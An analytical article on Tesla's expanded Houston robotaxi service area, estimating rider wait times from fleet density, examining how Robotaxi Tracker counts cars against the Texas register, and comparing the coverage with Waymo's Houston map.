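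Both accounts could be right if Tesla added a trip time to the booking screen between them, or if McKanna saw the figure after booking. Robotaxi riders can follow a trip's progress in the app and on the car's touchscreen, and Overton could see his estimate in August before he got out of the car. It's also possible that the 40 minutes was a pickup ETA and the meaning changed in the retelling. McKanna is unlikely to have confused the two himself, because his website records waiting times. Lambert's wording also suggests time in the car, so the figure was probably a trip estimate.

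If the 40 minutes was a trip estimate, the possible causes can be compared by how much time each would add. The figures in the table below are rough illustrations for a two-block downtown trip at 12 mph, unless otherwise noted.

| Possible cause | Assumption | Likely length of the trip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-way streets | The car drives eight blocks instead of two, at a minute per block | About 8 minutes |
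| One temporary closure | The car drives around a blocked circle 2,000 feet across | Under 5 minutes |
| A closed district | The car drives halfway around downtown, which covers nearly two square miles | About 15 minutes |
| Forbidden rail crossings | The nearest permitted crossing is four miles away | About 40 minutes |
| A faulty estimate | The route is short and only the displayed time is wrong | A few minutes, whatever the app shows |

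One-way streets alone don't explain the delay well, because a car may have to go around a block or two but soon reaches a street in the right direction. The estimate for a closure comes from Tesla's plan for first responders, which lets police or fire crews have Tesla block service within 1,000 feet of a location, for about an hour by default. A car can drive around that circle quickly unless it contains the only permitted crossing for miles.

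A closed district could explain both the refused pin and a detour. But downtown is too small for a detour around it to add 40 minutes, so the closed area would have to extend well beyond downtown or combine with some other barrier.

The main remaining explanations are a long detour around forbidden links and a faulty estimate. The detour has the better precedent, because the Austin rider sat through one. The faulty estimate requires fewer assumptions about Houston, where no source has documented a ban on crossing the tracks, and Overton's case shows how unstable the displayed time can be. Either or both could have produced McKanna's quote, and the evidence is not enough to tell which.

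The route on the app's map could largely settle why the trip was quoted at 40 minutes. A loop of several miles would suggest that some roads or crossings were forbidden to the cars, while a two-block line would suggest a bad estimate. If the app showed no route, a tester could request the same trip several times and then try pairs of corners farther along the suspected barrier. Quoted times that got steadily shorter toward one end would show where the cars were allowed to cross.

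## What a tenfold larger area does to waiting times

A passenger's wait for a car depends largely on fleet density, the number of cars in service per square mile of service area. Houston's 34 cars cover about 254 square miles, which is 0.13 per square mile, or one car for every seven and a half square miles. In the 25 square miles of the April zone, the same 34 cars would have come to 1.4 per square mile.

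The real drop in density was probably smaller, because Tesla had far fewer cars in Houston for much of the time when the zone was small. Axios reported two at the launch. Electrek (2026) counted six in early June and wrote that the number had not grown since launch, which conflicts with Axios' figure. Six cars in 25 square miles is 0.24 per square mile, so density fell by a little under half from its June level when the zone grew. It is unclear when Tesla added the other 28 cars. If they arrived shortly before the expansion, riders in Jersey Village had 34 cars to themselves only briefly.

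### The distance to the nearest free car

Only free cars, those with no passenger and no pickup under way, can shorten a wait. The standard estimate treats them as dots scattered at random over a large area. If there are d free cars per square mile, a circle with a radius of r miles around the rider contains πdr² of them on average, since its area is πr² square miles. Under that assumption, the chance that the circle contains no free cars is e^(−πdr²), where e is about 2.718. This is also the chance that the nearest free car is more than r miles away.

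Adding up that chance over every possible r, with an integral from zero to infinity, gives the mean straight-line distance m to the nearest free car, in miles:

m = 1/(2√d)

Kleywegt and Shao (2021), in *Optimizing Pricing, Repositioning, En-Route Time, and Idle Time in Ride-Hailing Systems*, derive a slightly more general version and trace the underlying rule to a 1996 paper by Arnott. *Regulating TNCs* (2019), a paper on rules for companies such as Uber and Lyft, explains the square root with an example of free cars spaced in a regular grid across a square city. Each car has its own square to cover. If the same cars spread over ten times the area, each square becomes ten times as large, but its sides become only √10, or about 3.2, times as long. The distance to the nearest car grows by the same factor.

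The table below converts straight-line distance into driving time by adding 30% to the distance and assuming an average speed of 20 mph on city streets. On a perfect street grid, Kleywegt and Shao's version of the estimate gives a distance 25% longer than the straight line, and one-way streets and other obstacles lengthen the drive a little more.

| Free cars | Mean distance in 25 square miles | Drive to the rider | Mean distance in 254 square miles | Drive to the rider |
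| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 34 | 0.43 miles | 2 minutes | 1.37 miles | 5 minutes |
| 11 | 0.75 miles | 3 minutes | 2.4 miles | 9 minutes |
| 4 | 1.25 miles | 5 minutes | 4.0 miles | 16 minutes |

All 34 cars would be free only if nobody in Houston was using the service. If 11 were free, roughly a third of the fleet, a car would take about 9 minutes on average to reach a rider in the larger area. By the formula for the circle, about 13% of riders would have no free car within a 15-minute drive.

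Tesla would need about 345 free cars in the new zone to match the 0.43-mile distance that 34 would give in the old one. That is nearly half of the Model Ys on the whole Texas registry in early December. Smaller additions would still help, but with diminishing returns. Going from 11 free cars to 44 would halve the distance, and adding another 33 would cut the remaining distance by only about a quarter.

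### How slow trips use up free cars

Kleywegt and Shao divide a ride-hailing car's time into four parts: carrying riders, driving to pick them up, moving empty to a better position, and standing idle. Only the idle cars count toward d in this estimate. A larger area therefore lengthens waits both because the nearest idle car is farther away and because the longer drive to each rider leaves fewer cars idle for the next one.

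An invented example shows the size of the second effect. Suppose Houston riders request 40 rides an hour, spread evenly, and each ride lasts 25 minutes. About 17 of the 34 cars would be carrying passengers at any moment. In the old zone, a car would reach its rider in under 3 minutes, so fewer than two cars would be driving to pickups and 15 or 16 would be free. In the new area, the fleet would settle at 11 free cars and six driving to pickups, with each pickup taking 9 minutes to reach.

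If the rides last 30 minutes, 20 cars would be on trips, leaving 14 to wait for requests or drive to pickups. That would still be enough in the old zone, where about 12 cars would be free and waits would be around 3 minutes. In the new area, 14 cars would be slightly too few. With five free, the drive to each rider would take about 14 minutes, which would occupy just over nine more cars and bring the total above 14. Keeping more or fewer cars free would raise that total further. The fleet would fall behind, and some riders would have to queue or give up.

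Rides probably got longer in Houston on 26 October, since people can now travel much farther within the service area. Detours also lengthen rides. The 70-minute Austin trip that Lambert described kept a car from other riders for an extra hour. One such trip has little effect on the average wait, because removing one of 11 free cars raises the mean distance to the nearest free car by only 5%. But a few extra minutes on every ride could leave a small fleet unable to keep up with demand.

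Li, Dimakis and Courcoubetis (2025) analyze this vicious cycle, which researchers call a "wild goose chase", in *Repositioning, Ride-matching, and Abandonment in On-demand Ride-hailing Platforms*. They show that a service that always sends the nearest free car can settle into more than one steady state with the same fleet and demand. In the bad one, cars spend much of their time driving to distant riders, and many customers give up before the service finds them a car. Their model includes human drivers who choose where to look for work, whereas Tesla can direct its cars centrally, but in both cases longer drives to riders leave fewer cars free.

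One remedy is to limit how far a car may go for a pickup. Li and colleagues propose two limits, one for when a new customer appears and one for when a car becomes free, and adjust both to the supply of cars. Kleywegt and Shao's model also includes a limit, and riders whose nearest car is beyond it are told that no car is available. Tesla's "no rides available nearby" message could come from a similar rule, though the company has not disclosed one. With 11 free cars and a 15-minute limit, the app would turn away about 13% of requests in the new Houston area and practically none in the old zone. A limit therefore keeps waits shorter for most riders, but it refuses more requests from places with few cars nearby.

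### What the formula leaves out

Empty cars gather where riders last got out or where the operator sends them to wait. This can shorten waits if Tesla parks its cars near the busiest streets, or lengthen them if the cars collect far from riders. *Modeling Ride-Sourcing Matching and Pickup Processes based on Additive Gaussian Process Models* (2022) examined records from a ride-hailing market and found supply and demand out of balance between zones. Two of the zones had easily enough cars to match the demand, but passengers there still faced long pickup queues.

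The rocket shape also makes waits longer, because a long, narrow area has more edge than a compact one of the same size. The formula assumes free cars in every direction, but a rider at the edge has them on only one side. With half a circle to search, the mean distance is 41% longer, and with a quarter of a circle, as in a right-angled corner, it is twice as long. When few cars are free, the search radius is so large that the boundary cuts off part of the circle even for riders some way inside it.

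Long trips also leave cars in the wrong place. If several people ride from Jersey Village to downtown in the evening, their cars end up about 42 minutes from the suburb by surface streets. Moving empty cars is generally worthwhile. In Kleywegt and Shao's simulations, a policy that adjusted prices but never moved empty cars earned very low profits in every test. But a car returning to the suburbs is of little use to a rider there for most of the drive.

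Some Model Ys are also out of service for charging or cleaning, which Tesla has had to fit around 24-hour operation since 12 November.

Because there are roads the cars aren't allowed to use, straight-line distance is a poor guide to which car is closest. A free car half a mile away, on the far side of a railway it isn't allowed to cross, could be farther by road than one three miles away on the rider's side.

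Clustering could make real waits shorter or longer than those in the table, but the others would all make them longer. The table also leaves out the time the app takes to assign a car and the rider's walk to it. The 9-minute figure is therefore closer to a best case for 11 free cars than to a forecast. The larger unknown is how many cars are usually free, which Tesla does not publish.

### Waits that reporters measured

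The best measurements come from Austin, where a Reuters reporter checked the wait for a Tesla robotaxi eight times a day, from morning to evening, for three weeks in April 2026. That makes 168 checks if the reporter kept to the schedule every day. The wait exceeded 15 minutes about half of the time and was at least 25 minutes on more than a quarter of the checks. No car was available 27% of the time. It is unclear from the article whether the long waits include those cases.

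Tesla had about 50 cars in Austin at the time, according to a presentation by city officials that Reuters cited. Axios gave the service area as 244 square miles, so there were about 0.2 cars per square mile, roughly 50% more than in Houston after the October expansion. If all 50 cars had been free, the nearest one would have been about 1.1 miles away by the formula, a 4-minute drive. A 15-minute wait corresponds to about four free cars in the city.

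The gap between 50 and four probably has several causes. Many of the 50 cars must have been busy or out of service at any given time. Only about a dozen were fully driverless, and those operated in only part of the area. Traffic may also have been slower than 20 mph.

The app had no car 27% of the time. If the number of free cars had varied at random around an average of four, it would have been zero only about 2% of the time, so the shortages must have come in clusters, for example at rush hour or when Tesla took many cars off the road at once. Rain is one possible cause, because the service shut down in wet weather that spring.

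The evidence from Houston is much thinner. In the suburban zone, the Reuters reporter whose second booking the app canceled had seen an ETA of 13 minutes. Two random points in a square of 25 square miles are 2.6 miles apart on average, or about 10 minutes by car on the assumptions used above, so 13 minutes is about what one would expect if only one car was free in the whole zone. The car was the same one that had given her the first ride, which is consistent with this, and she could not find another. Distances in the old zone were short, but it had so few cars that her service was still unreliable.

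Nobody appears to have published a series of wait times for Houston since the expansion. McKanna's 40 minutes was probably the length of the trip, and Lambert doesn't say separately how long the wait for a car was. Robotaxi Tracker would be the obvious source, but it has had trouble collecting Tesla's wait times. The Austin page of its *Live wait times* has carried a notice that tracking was down because "the provider is blocking data collection".

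The April results from Austin are a reasonable warning for Houston, though not a prediction, since Houston now has fewer cars per square mile than Austin had then. If few Houstonians use the app, most of the 34 cars could be free for much of the day and the average wait could be well under 10 minutes. That would be competitive with Uber, which showed an 8-minute wait in Dallas on the Monday afternoon when a Reuters reporter there could not get a Robotaxi.

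### Enlarging the map before adding cars

Tesla had used this approach in Austin in late March, when it enlarged the area for cars without a safety monitor. Sightings on social media suggested that only four to eight such cars were running at the time, and Electrek's *Tesla expands unsupervised ‘Robotaxi’ area in Austin* (2026) called the change "expanding the map, not the fleet". By early September, Tesla had more than 200 driverless cars across its cities in Texas and Florida, according to Robotaxi Tracker's count in The Texas Tribune (2026), compared with 59 cars in its entire robotaxi fleet in June.

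One sensible reason to enlarge the map first is to gain experience of more varied roads. Tesla would learn little about downtown from a fleet that stayed around Jersey Village and Willowbrook. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, which plans to operate in Houston, describes the city as its "most sprawling market to date", with complicated service roads, unusual merges, heavy rain and flooding. In a statement carried by CultureMap, it calls driving there "a rigorous test of our technology across geography and terrain". Zoox is promoting its own launch, but its description of the roads is fair.

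Tesla could collect much of that experience without passengers, however, so this reason alone does not justify opening the whole area to riders. Tesla can also learn things from paying customers, such as where people want to go, which pickup points cause trouble and when demand peaks. A few dozen cars may be enough to learn that.

凤凰网 expects the Houston fleet's driverless miles to grow faster now that the area is larger, and they probably will. Mileage is a poor measure of the benefit, though, because some of the extra miles will come from empty cars driving farther to pick people up.

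Access is a stronger argument for the expansion. A ride must start and end inside the service area, so ten times the area allows roughly a hundred times as many combinations of start and destination. People want to make many of these trips, including those between the northwestern suburbs and downtown. For someone who lived outside the April zone, a 20-minute wait is better than no service.

Tesla also had a reason to keep its fleet small. According to Electrek's June report, Musk had said the company was waiting for version 15 of its Full Self-Driving software before expanding the fleet aggressively. If Tesla trusts its software enough for a few dozen cars but not yet for several hundred, a larger map lets it offer more trips while limiting how many cars a software fault could affect. Electrek objected that Musk had attached similar hopes to earlier updates that didn't fulfill them.

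The expansion mainly hurts riders who already had the service. If 11 of the 34 cars are free, a rider in Willowbrook waits an average of about 9 minutes on the new map, compared with 3 if Tesla had kept all 34 cars in the old zone. The increase since June is smaller, because two free cars out of six would have meant a wait of about 7 minutes then. Riders in the old zone probably missed out on an improvement more than they lost a good service.

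Unpredictable waits may bother riders more than a long average wait. A commuter can plan around a steady 15 minutes, but not around a service that has no cars on a quarter of attempts, as in Austin in April. Tesla could have reduced that risk by opening downtown first and the corridor later, or by enlarging the area in steps as cars arrived. At the June density of 0.24 cars per square mile, 34 cars could have covered about 140 square miles, which is more than five times the April zone and probably enough to include downtown.

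## How Robotaxi Tracker counts cars and waiting times

The estimates of Houston waiting times depend on Robotaxi Tracker's count of 34 cars. Ethan McKanna created the site and ran the downtown test, so most of the independent evidence about the larger map comes from one person. The site publishes its method, and a Texas state register has provided a partial check on its counts since May 2026.

### The student who built the tracker

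McKanna was a 19-year-old engineering student at Texas A&M University when Electrek (2025) wrote about his tracker that December. Tesla was not disclosing the size of its fleet, and his figures attracted attention because they were so low. He had found 32 cars but thought fewer than 10 were in use at once. Landymore used these figures to mock the company in *The Number of Robotaxis Tesla Is Actually Running Will Make You Snort*.

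In February 2026, Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that the site's creator had since secured an internship on Tesla's Robotaxi team. According to Lambert, he worked there that summer and had left by late October.

He also rides with Tesla's competitors. In May, the podcast The Driverless Digest interviewed him as a "power user" about taking Waymo cars through Uber. He can therefore compare Houston's map with others, and he would recognize the difference between a refused location and a shortage of cars. His time at Tesla may have taught him how the company draws its maps, but any rider could run the same test by moving a pin.

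He may be biased for or against Tesla. As a former intern, he may hope to return to the company or may hold a grievance, though there is no public sign of either. He may also owe Tesla confidentiality, which would prevent him from explaining a restriction even if he knew the reason for it. His site benefits from attention, and the word "fake" attracts more of it than "incomplete" would. According to the notice on its Austin page, Tesla has also blocked the site from collecting waiting times. These are reasons to be careful with his opinion that Houston's map is the worst, but they matter much less for the video, because anyone can read the app's message in it.

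### License plates and photographs

Robotaxi Tracker's *Methodology*, last updated on 11 April 2026, describes how a car enters the count. A person who spots a robotaxi signs in, enters its license plate, uploads one to three photographs and names the service area. An administrator checks the plate's format, the photographs and the area, and looks for duplicates. After approval, the site records when someone first spotted the car and deletes the photographs to protect the user's privacy, so outsiders cannot check the evidence later.

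The main number on the homepage includes only "rider vehicles", the cars that carry customers. Administrators mark other cars as test vehicles. In April the site classed every Cybercab as a test vehicle. Some Cybercabs have carried riders since September, and if the site now counts them, it must have changed that rule.

These checks make it hard to add a nonexistent car, but the site can easily miss real ones. According to the site, its figures "may significantly undercount the actual fleet size". The undercount probably varies by city, because cities with more Tesla enthusiasts will produce more sightings.

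The count can also be too high. The site's chart of Tesla's fleet adds each car on the date of its first sighting, and the published method has no rule for removing cars that Tesla has retired. The site also lists each car under one primary service area, so if Tesla moved a Model Y from Houston to San Antonio, the car could stay on the Houston list until someone noticed it in San Antonio.

When the site estimates the miles driven in Austin, it treats a car as active from its first sighting until 30 days after its last. It then spreads Tesla's official mileage over the days between reports, giving more to days with more active cars. For example, Tesla reported 250,000 miles by 22 October 2025 and 650,000 by 28 January 2026, so the site divides 400,000 miles among the days between. Applying the same 30-day cutoff to the city counts would remove retired cars, but also working cars that nobody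 had photographed for a month.

Repeated sightings could show roughly how many cars the site is missing, using the same method ecologists use to estimate fish populations. Suppose people photographed 20 different cars in Houston one week and 20 the next, and 12 of the second group were also in the first. The first week's photographs would have captured about 60% of the fleet, which implies a total of about 33 cars. The estimate would be too low if some cars worked mainly in places where few people photograph them.

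### Waits at fixed points

In December 2025, McKanna told Electrek that his server checked Tesla's system every five minutes for the ETA at about 10 locations. That comes to nearly 2,900 readings a day. The server used the same interface that the app uses to get the wait time it shows before a booking. Over one week in December, the tracker found the Austin service unavailable about 60% of the time.

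The tracker counts a point as available only if Tesla's system returns a waiting time in minutes. It counts high demand, no service and errors as unavailable, so a fault in the tracker's own connection could look like a shortage of cars. Two readings five minutes apart usually describe the same situation, so the readings provide less information than the same number of independent ones would.

The tracker's 60% is more than twice the share of checks in which Reuters found no car in Austin. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Reuters checked four months later and only between morning and evening, while the tracker's server ran around the clock.

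Fixed points are useful for detecting when a service is short of cars, but not where the app refuses pickups. A point in such a place would never return an ETA, and the tracker would record it as unavailable, just as it would if all the cars were busy. The site's operator would probably replace the point with one that worked.

Whether the tracker measures waits in Houston is unconfirmed. The April version of its method names only Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, but it was published a week before the Houston service opened, and no later version seems to be public. The site's phone app is described as showing live availability at pickup points, but the description doesn't list the cities. Robotaxi Tracker also asks riders to report their waits. Those reports could fill a gap in Houston, though people are more likely to report a 40-minute wait than a 6-minute one.

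Robotaxi Tracker had counted a total of 25 driverless Teslas in Austin, Dallas and Houston by 30 April, according to Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Tracker*.

### From waiting times to a number of cars

The tracker also uses ETAs to estimate how many cars are active. It takes the readings from the last 30 minutes, finds the median ETA at each point and leaves out points with no ETA. It limits unusually short and long values, then converts each ETA into a radius, the distance from which a car could reach the point in that time. The published method does not include the assumed speed. If a car averaged 20 mph and its route were 30% longer than the straight line, an ETA of 8 minutes would give a radius of about two miles.

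The program calculates the upper bound by placing cars only at the sampled points and searching for the smallest number that would put a car within the radius of every point. It calculates the lower bound by searching for the largest group of points in which no two could share a car, since each point in that group must have its own.

In a hypothetical example, five points lie three miles apart along a straight road, each with an ETA of 8 minutes. A car at one point is too far from the next to reach it in that time, so the upper bound is five cars. But a car halfway between two neighboring points would be a mile and a half from each and could serve both. No car could serve two points six miles apart, so the first, third and fifth points need separate cars, and the lower bound is three. The site publishes this range with a middle estimate, the geometric mean of the bounds, which here is √(3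 × 5), or about four cars.

Tesla may have more cars on the road than the upper bound. The method estimates the fewest cars that could explain the ETAs, and a car in the middle of a long ride doesn't affect them. The upper bound also can't exceed the number of sampled points, since one car at every point is always enough to explain the ETAs. With 10 points, it would be at most 10, even if all 34 Houston cars were working.

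Inflated ETAs lower the estimate. If Tesla's system showed 16 minutes at each of the five points instead of 8, the radius would double to about four miles. Cars at the second and fourth points would then cover all five, and both bounds would fall to two, halving the estimate even though no car had moved. The site acknowledges this weakness and says that too few points, or badly spread ones, also distort the result.

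The homepage shows a separate estimate of how many cars are idle, calculated from ETAs. An ETA of 6 minutes may come from an idle car 6 minutes away, or from a busy car that will drop off its passenger in 4 minutes and then drive for 2. A very short ETA is more informative because it nearly always means that an idle car is close by, so the formula weights the shortest ETA at 70% and the average ETA at 30%.

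One of the site's examples has 12 points, a shortest ETA of 2 minutes and an average of 5:

- The score for the shortest ETA is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.
- The score for the average is 1 − 5/12 = 0.58.
- The combined score is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.58 × 0.3 = 0.73.
- The estimate is 0.73 × √12 × 1.5 = 3.8, which the site rounds to 4 idle cars.

The method takes a square root because the same cars often appear at neighboring points. McKanna appears to have chosen the weights and the factor of 1.5 by judgment, as the description of the method includes no test against a known number of cars.

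The formula also ignores the size of the service area. Under the nearest-car formula, with the same assumptions about speed and roads, an average drive of 5 minutes implies about 4 free cars in 25 square miles but about 39 in 254. The tracker's estimate of 4 would have been reasonable for Houston's April zone but too low by a factor of almost ten for the October map. With 12 points, the tracker could estimate only 5 cars even if every ETA were zero. It would need about 50 points to show 11 idle cars.

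For Houston, the number of plates is therefore more useful than either estimate based on ETAs, even though it includes cars that may not be working at a given moment.

### Checking the count against the state register

Since 28 May 2026, companies have needed state authorization to run driverless cars commercially in Texas. Each authorized company adds and deletes vehicles on its own active list, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The department's register gave the public the first official count of Tesla's Texas fleet, 42 cars, according to Insurance Journal (2026). By 9 June the number was 59.

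Later counts come from people who republish the register. Platform Aeronaut's *Texas registry* listed 314 Teslas on 1 September, including 269 Model Ys and 45 Cybercabs. The most detailed account for November is IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), which cites the TxDMV records. The list had included 573 Cybercabs since late October. On the afternoon of 17 November, Tesla added 200 more and one Model Y, bringing the total to 1,507 vehicles, with 773 Cybercabs and 734 Model Ys.

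*Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that another 285 Cybercabs joined the register on 26 November, a one-day record, and that riders had logged 518 of the 1,107 by then. The table compares the register with the nearest counts from sightings.

| Period in 2026 | Texas register | Count from sightings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spring | 42 Teslas on 28 May | 25 driverless Teslas in Texas on 30 April |
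| Early September | 314 Teslas, including 269 Model Ys | More than 200 driverless Teslas in Texas and Florida |
| Late November | 1,107 Cybercabs | 518 Cybercabs |

The spring figures are hard to compare because they are four weeks apart and may cover different cars. All 25 cars in the tracker's count were driverless, but some of the registered cars may still have had safety monitors. A Bloomberg reporter took 10 rides in Austin around that time, and three had monitors, according to Insurance Journal.

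September offers the best comparison between the tracker and the register. Tesla was not yet carrying riders in Cybercabs at the start of the month, so only the 269 Model Ys on the register are relevant. If the tracker's total was just over 200, it was about three quarters of that number. The share for Texas was probably lower, since the tracker's total included some cars in Florida. The other registered Model Ys either had not been spotted or were not yet working.

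If the tracker had also found three quarters of the Houston fleet by October, its count of 34 would mean a fleet of about 45 cars. Waiting times would not change much, because the average drive to a rider would be only about 13% shorter if the same proportion of cars were free.

The November comparison makes the sightings look less complete than they were. Riders had little time to photograph the 285 cars Tesla had just registered, and may not have had the chance to see them. The list had 822 Cybercabs before that batch, and the 518 sightings equal 63% of that number. The figure of 518 comes only from Hale's article, so it is weaker evidence than the register totals.

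The Cybercab registrations have almost no bearing on Houston, because the car was operating only in Austin and Dallas in early December, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. The Model Y total is more relevant, and it had already reached its December level by 17 November. If Tesla enlarged the Houston fleet after that, it probably used cars already on the list.

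The state register gives a better total for Texas than the tracker does, but the tracker can place a car in Houston. The two could be combined using vehicle identification numbers, which Platform Aeronaut offers to its subscribers. The number is visible through a car's windshield, so someone who photographed it in Houston could match the car to its entry in the register.

### Measuring the served share

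Neither the tracker nor the register shows where the app accepts a pickup. Testers could find out by trying pickups at random pins, but the accuracy would depend heavily on how many pins they tried.

Suppose that the app refuses pins in 10% of the area. The chance that it accepts ten random pins in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so a tester could try ten places, get no refusals and wrongly conclude that the app serves the whole area. It takes 29 pins to bring the chance of getting no refusals below 5%.

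A larger sample can give a fairly precise estimate. If the app refused 60 pins out of 500, the refused share would be 12% and the served share 88%. The usual 95% margin of error for a share p measured with n pins is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If the app refuses 12% of 500 pins, the margin of error is about 2.8 percentage points, so the served share would probably be between 85% and 91%. This calculation works even if all the refusals are in one district, as long as the tester chooses the pins at random. McKanna's pin can't be part of such a sample because he posted it as an example of a refusal.

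A computer can choose the pins by generating random coordinates in a rectangle around the map and discarding those outside the boundary. Some of the remaining pins would land in a bayou, on a freeway or in the middle of a refinery, so the tester could move every pin to the nearest street address before trying it. Only "Location not available" should count as a refusal. If the app reports high demand, the tester should try that pin again later.

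A citywide survey would still provide little information about downtown, which covers nearly two of the 254 square miles. Only about four of the 500 pins would land there. If the app refused every pickup downtown and accepted every one elsewhere, the served share would still be above 99%, a correct figure but no use to someone downtown.

Downtown therefore needs its own sample. If the app refused 50 of 100 pins there, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a few closed streets from a mostly closed district. For the whole city, testers could give busy blocks more weight by choosing addresses in proportion to how many people travel to them.

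The survey would cost little because the app responds to a pin before the rider books a ride. At 20 seconds a pin, one person could check 500 pins in less than three hours. Several people could divide the work across different days and times, since a street that is closed one morning may be open that evening. A server like McKanna's could do it faster if Tesla allowed the requests.

Testers should also record how far the rider would have to walk to the car. Otherwise, a pickup 15 minutes away on foot would count as a success.

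## How Tesla's Houston map compares with Waymo's

Nobody appears to have run such a survey on any operator's map, so comparisons between Tesla and Waymo rest on rougher evidence. Within days of the Houston expansion, a map on X showed Tesla's area as about five times the size of Waymo's. In the same period, McKanna wrote that operators' maps often include places their cars don't serve, but that Houston's was probably the worst case he had seen. The sizes are fairly easy to check, but his ranking is much harder because it depends on how much of each map the cars serve.

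### The size of Waymo's Houston area

Waymo began carrying the public in Houston on 24 February 2026, almost two months before Tesla. KERA News (2026) described Waymo's first area as about 25 square miles inside the Interstate 610 loop, the freeway ring around the inner city. It included downtown, Midtown, Montrose and the Houston Heights. In May, Axios' *Waymo nearly doubles Houston service area before World Cup* (2026) reported that Waymo would expand to 50 square miles within weeks, adding East Downtown, the Texas Medical Center, northeast Houston and NRG Stadium, which was about to host World Cup matches.

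The map on X, which 凤凰网 attributes to the user @xdNiBoR, gives Waymo 49 square miles. That fits the company's figure and Axios, which gives 50 as the new total. ABC13's *Waymo announces expansion of service in Houston ahead of FIFA World Cup* (2026) is less clear, because its phrase "nearly 50 square mile expansion" could mean 50 new square miles on top of the original 25. Under that reading, which conflicts with Axios and the map, Waymo would have about 75 square miles and Tesla's area would be only 3.4 times as large.

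Waymo's own pages don't give the size of its Houston service area. *Where you can go* lists 315 square miles for Phoenix and more than 120 for Los Angeles, but has only a map for Houston. *Service areas* names the city without giving a size.

Waymo's Houston area has probably not changed since the summer. On 27 October, the day after Tesla's expansion, Waymo announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory, about as much as Tesla's whole Houston area. All of it was in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

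Tesla's 254 square miles are 5.2 times Waymo's 49, so "about five times" is correct. Tesla took the lead only on 26 October. In late April each company covered about 25 square miles in Houston, and Waymo then expanded, leaving Tesla with half as much area as Waymo.

Tesla very likely serves a larger area of Houston than Waymo, despite the pickups its app refused. Even if Waymo served every spot on its map, Tesla would have to refuse pickups across more than 80% of its own map to serve a smaller area. Downtown makes up less than 1% of Tesla's map.

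The extra area matters much less to people in the inner city. According to 凤凰网, Tesla's boundary encloses most of Waymo's area. For a trip between two places on both maps, the other 200 square miles make no difference. People also take more taxis in dense districts. If Tesla's map contained all of Waymo's, and each square mile there produced five times as many trips as a square mile elsewhere on Tesla's map, Tesla's map would cover about 1.8 times as many trip starts as Waymo's, despite being 5.2 times as large.

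### Waymo's fleet in Houston

Waymo doesn't appear to publish a current count of its Houston cars. Axios' *Waymo introduces autonomous rides in Houston* (2026) put the February fleet at "dozens" of Jaguar I-PACE SUVs, with plans for more. KPRC (2026), a Houston television station, put it at "a couple dozen".

Waymo's national total is little help in estimating how many cars it has in Houston. Semafor's sources put the total at 4,000 cars in October, with a target of 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Reuters story carried in *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Collins, 2026). Waymo operates in 15 cities, according to the same story, for an average of about 270 cars each. But the cities differ greatly in size and in how long they have had service, so Houston's share could be far below the average.

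A cautious estimate is that Waymo still has only the 24 or so cars it started with in Houston. That is about 0.5 per square mile across its 49 square miles, nearly four times Tesla's density in October, which Waymo could match with only seven cars. Tesla would need about 125 cars to reach Waymo's density. If a third of each fleet were free, the nearest-car formula would give an average drive to the rider of about 5 minutes for Waymo and 9 for Tesla.

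Waymo's actual waits could still be longer, because its cars may be much busier. The company told Axios in May that tens of thousands of people had already used the Houston service. In August it stopped requiring an invitation (Taylor, 2026, *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to anyone with the app in Houston*). By 2 December teenagers as young as 13 could ride without an adult (Barbee, 2026, *Waymo launches driverless rides for teens in Houston*). Both changes bring in customers, and a fleet of 24 would struggle to serve them all. Waymo has probably added cars for that reason, but the number is unknown.

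### Where a Waymo will stop

Waymo's instructions deal more with walking to the car than with refused pickups. According to a help page from Google, Waymo's sister company, riders can tap a symbol beside the pickup location to see other options, or select "Adjust on map" and move the map to a spot they prefer. They may still have to walk to the car. It waits up to five minutes, two minutes less than Tesla's, but on a busy road it may have to move sooner to avoid blocking traffic.

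Waymo riders who find walking difficult can turn on a setting called "Minimize walking time". According to Waymo's *Accessibility features*, the car then stops on the rider's side of the street, although the rider may still have to walk for a few minutes. Waymo therefore admits that its cars can't stop everywhere inside its maps, but it does not appear to publish a map of the places they can't reach.

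Human-driven services also have gaps in coverage. Uber blocks pickups in certain zones and highlights them in red, so a rider can see where to move the pin. In McKanna's video, Tesla's app displayed a message to move the map but didn't show how far. Tesla could mark blocked areas downtown the way Uber does.

Moving a pickup and refusing it are counted differently, which complicates any comparison of the share of locations each company serves. Suppose neither company's cars can stop outside a certain theater, but both can stop at a corner two blocks away. The theater counts as served if Waymo's app accepts the request and sends the rider to that corner, but as unserved if Tesla's app refuses the pin and the rider finds the same corner by moving it. A fair comparison would set a maximum walk, perhaps three minutes, and count any longer one as a failure.

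InsideEVs' *‘Completely Drove Straight Past Us’* describes a man who hailed a Waymo late at night and had the pickup location change four times. His case differs from McKanna's because Waymo's app accepted the request and then failed to settle on a stopping place, which suggests a problem with choosing kerbs rather than a district closed to its cars.

No one seems to have documented a Waymo refusal in downtown Houston like the one in McKanna's video. Waymo had tens of thousands of riders by May, so a large closed district in the middle of its map would probably have drawn complaints. Smaller gaps could easily have gone unnoticed, especially if the app moved the pickup point instead of refusing the ride.

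### Which streets come first

Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo tries to contact city employees before its cars arrive to map the roads or start testing. Detailed maps for self-driving cars typically record lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights, so an operator can decide in advance where its cars may stop.

Waymo started in Houston with a small area in the center and roughly doubled it after about three months. It also admitted passengers gradually. In Waymo's launch announcement (2026), city council member Sallie Alcorn called the service "limited access public rides", and Waymo opened it to everyone six months later.

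If Tesla's technology "works anywhere", as Musk has said, the company can open a large area without studying every street first, and people in the suburbs get a service years before a slower company would reach them. But Tesla may find some gaps in its service only after publishing the map. Its map may therefore include streets it isn't ready to serve, while Waymo is likely to leave such streets outside its boundary, where riders can see that they need another way to travel.

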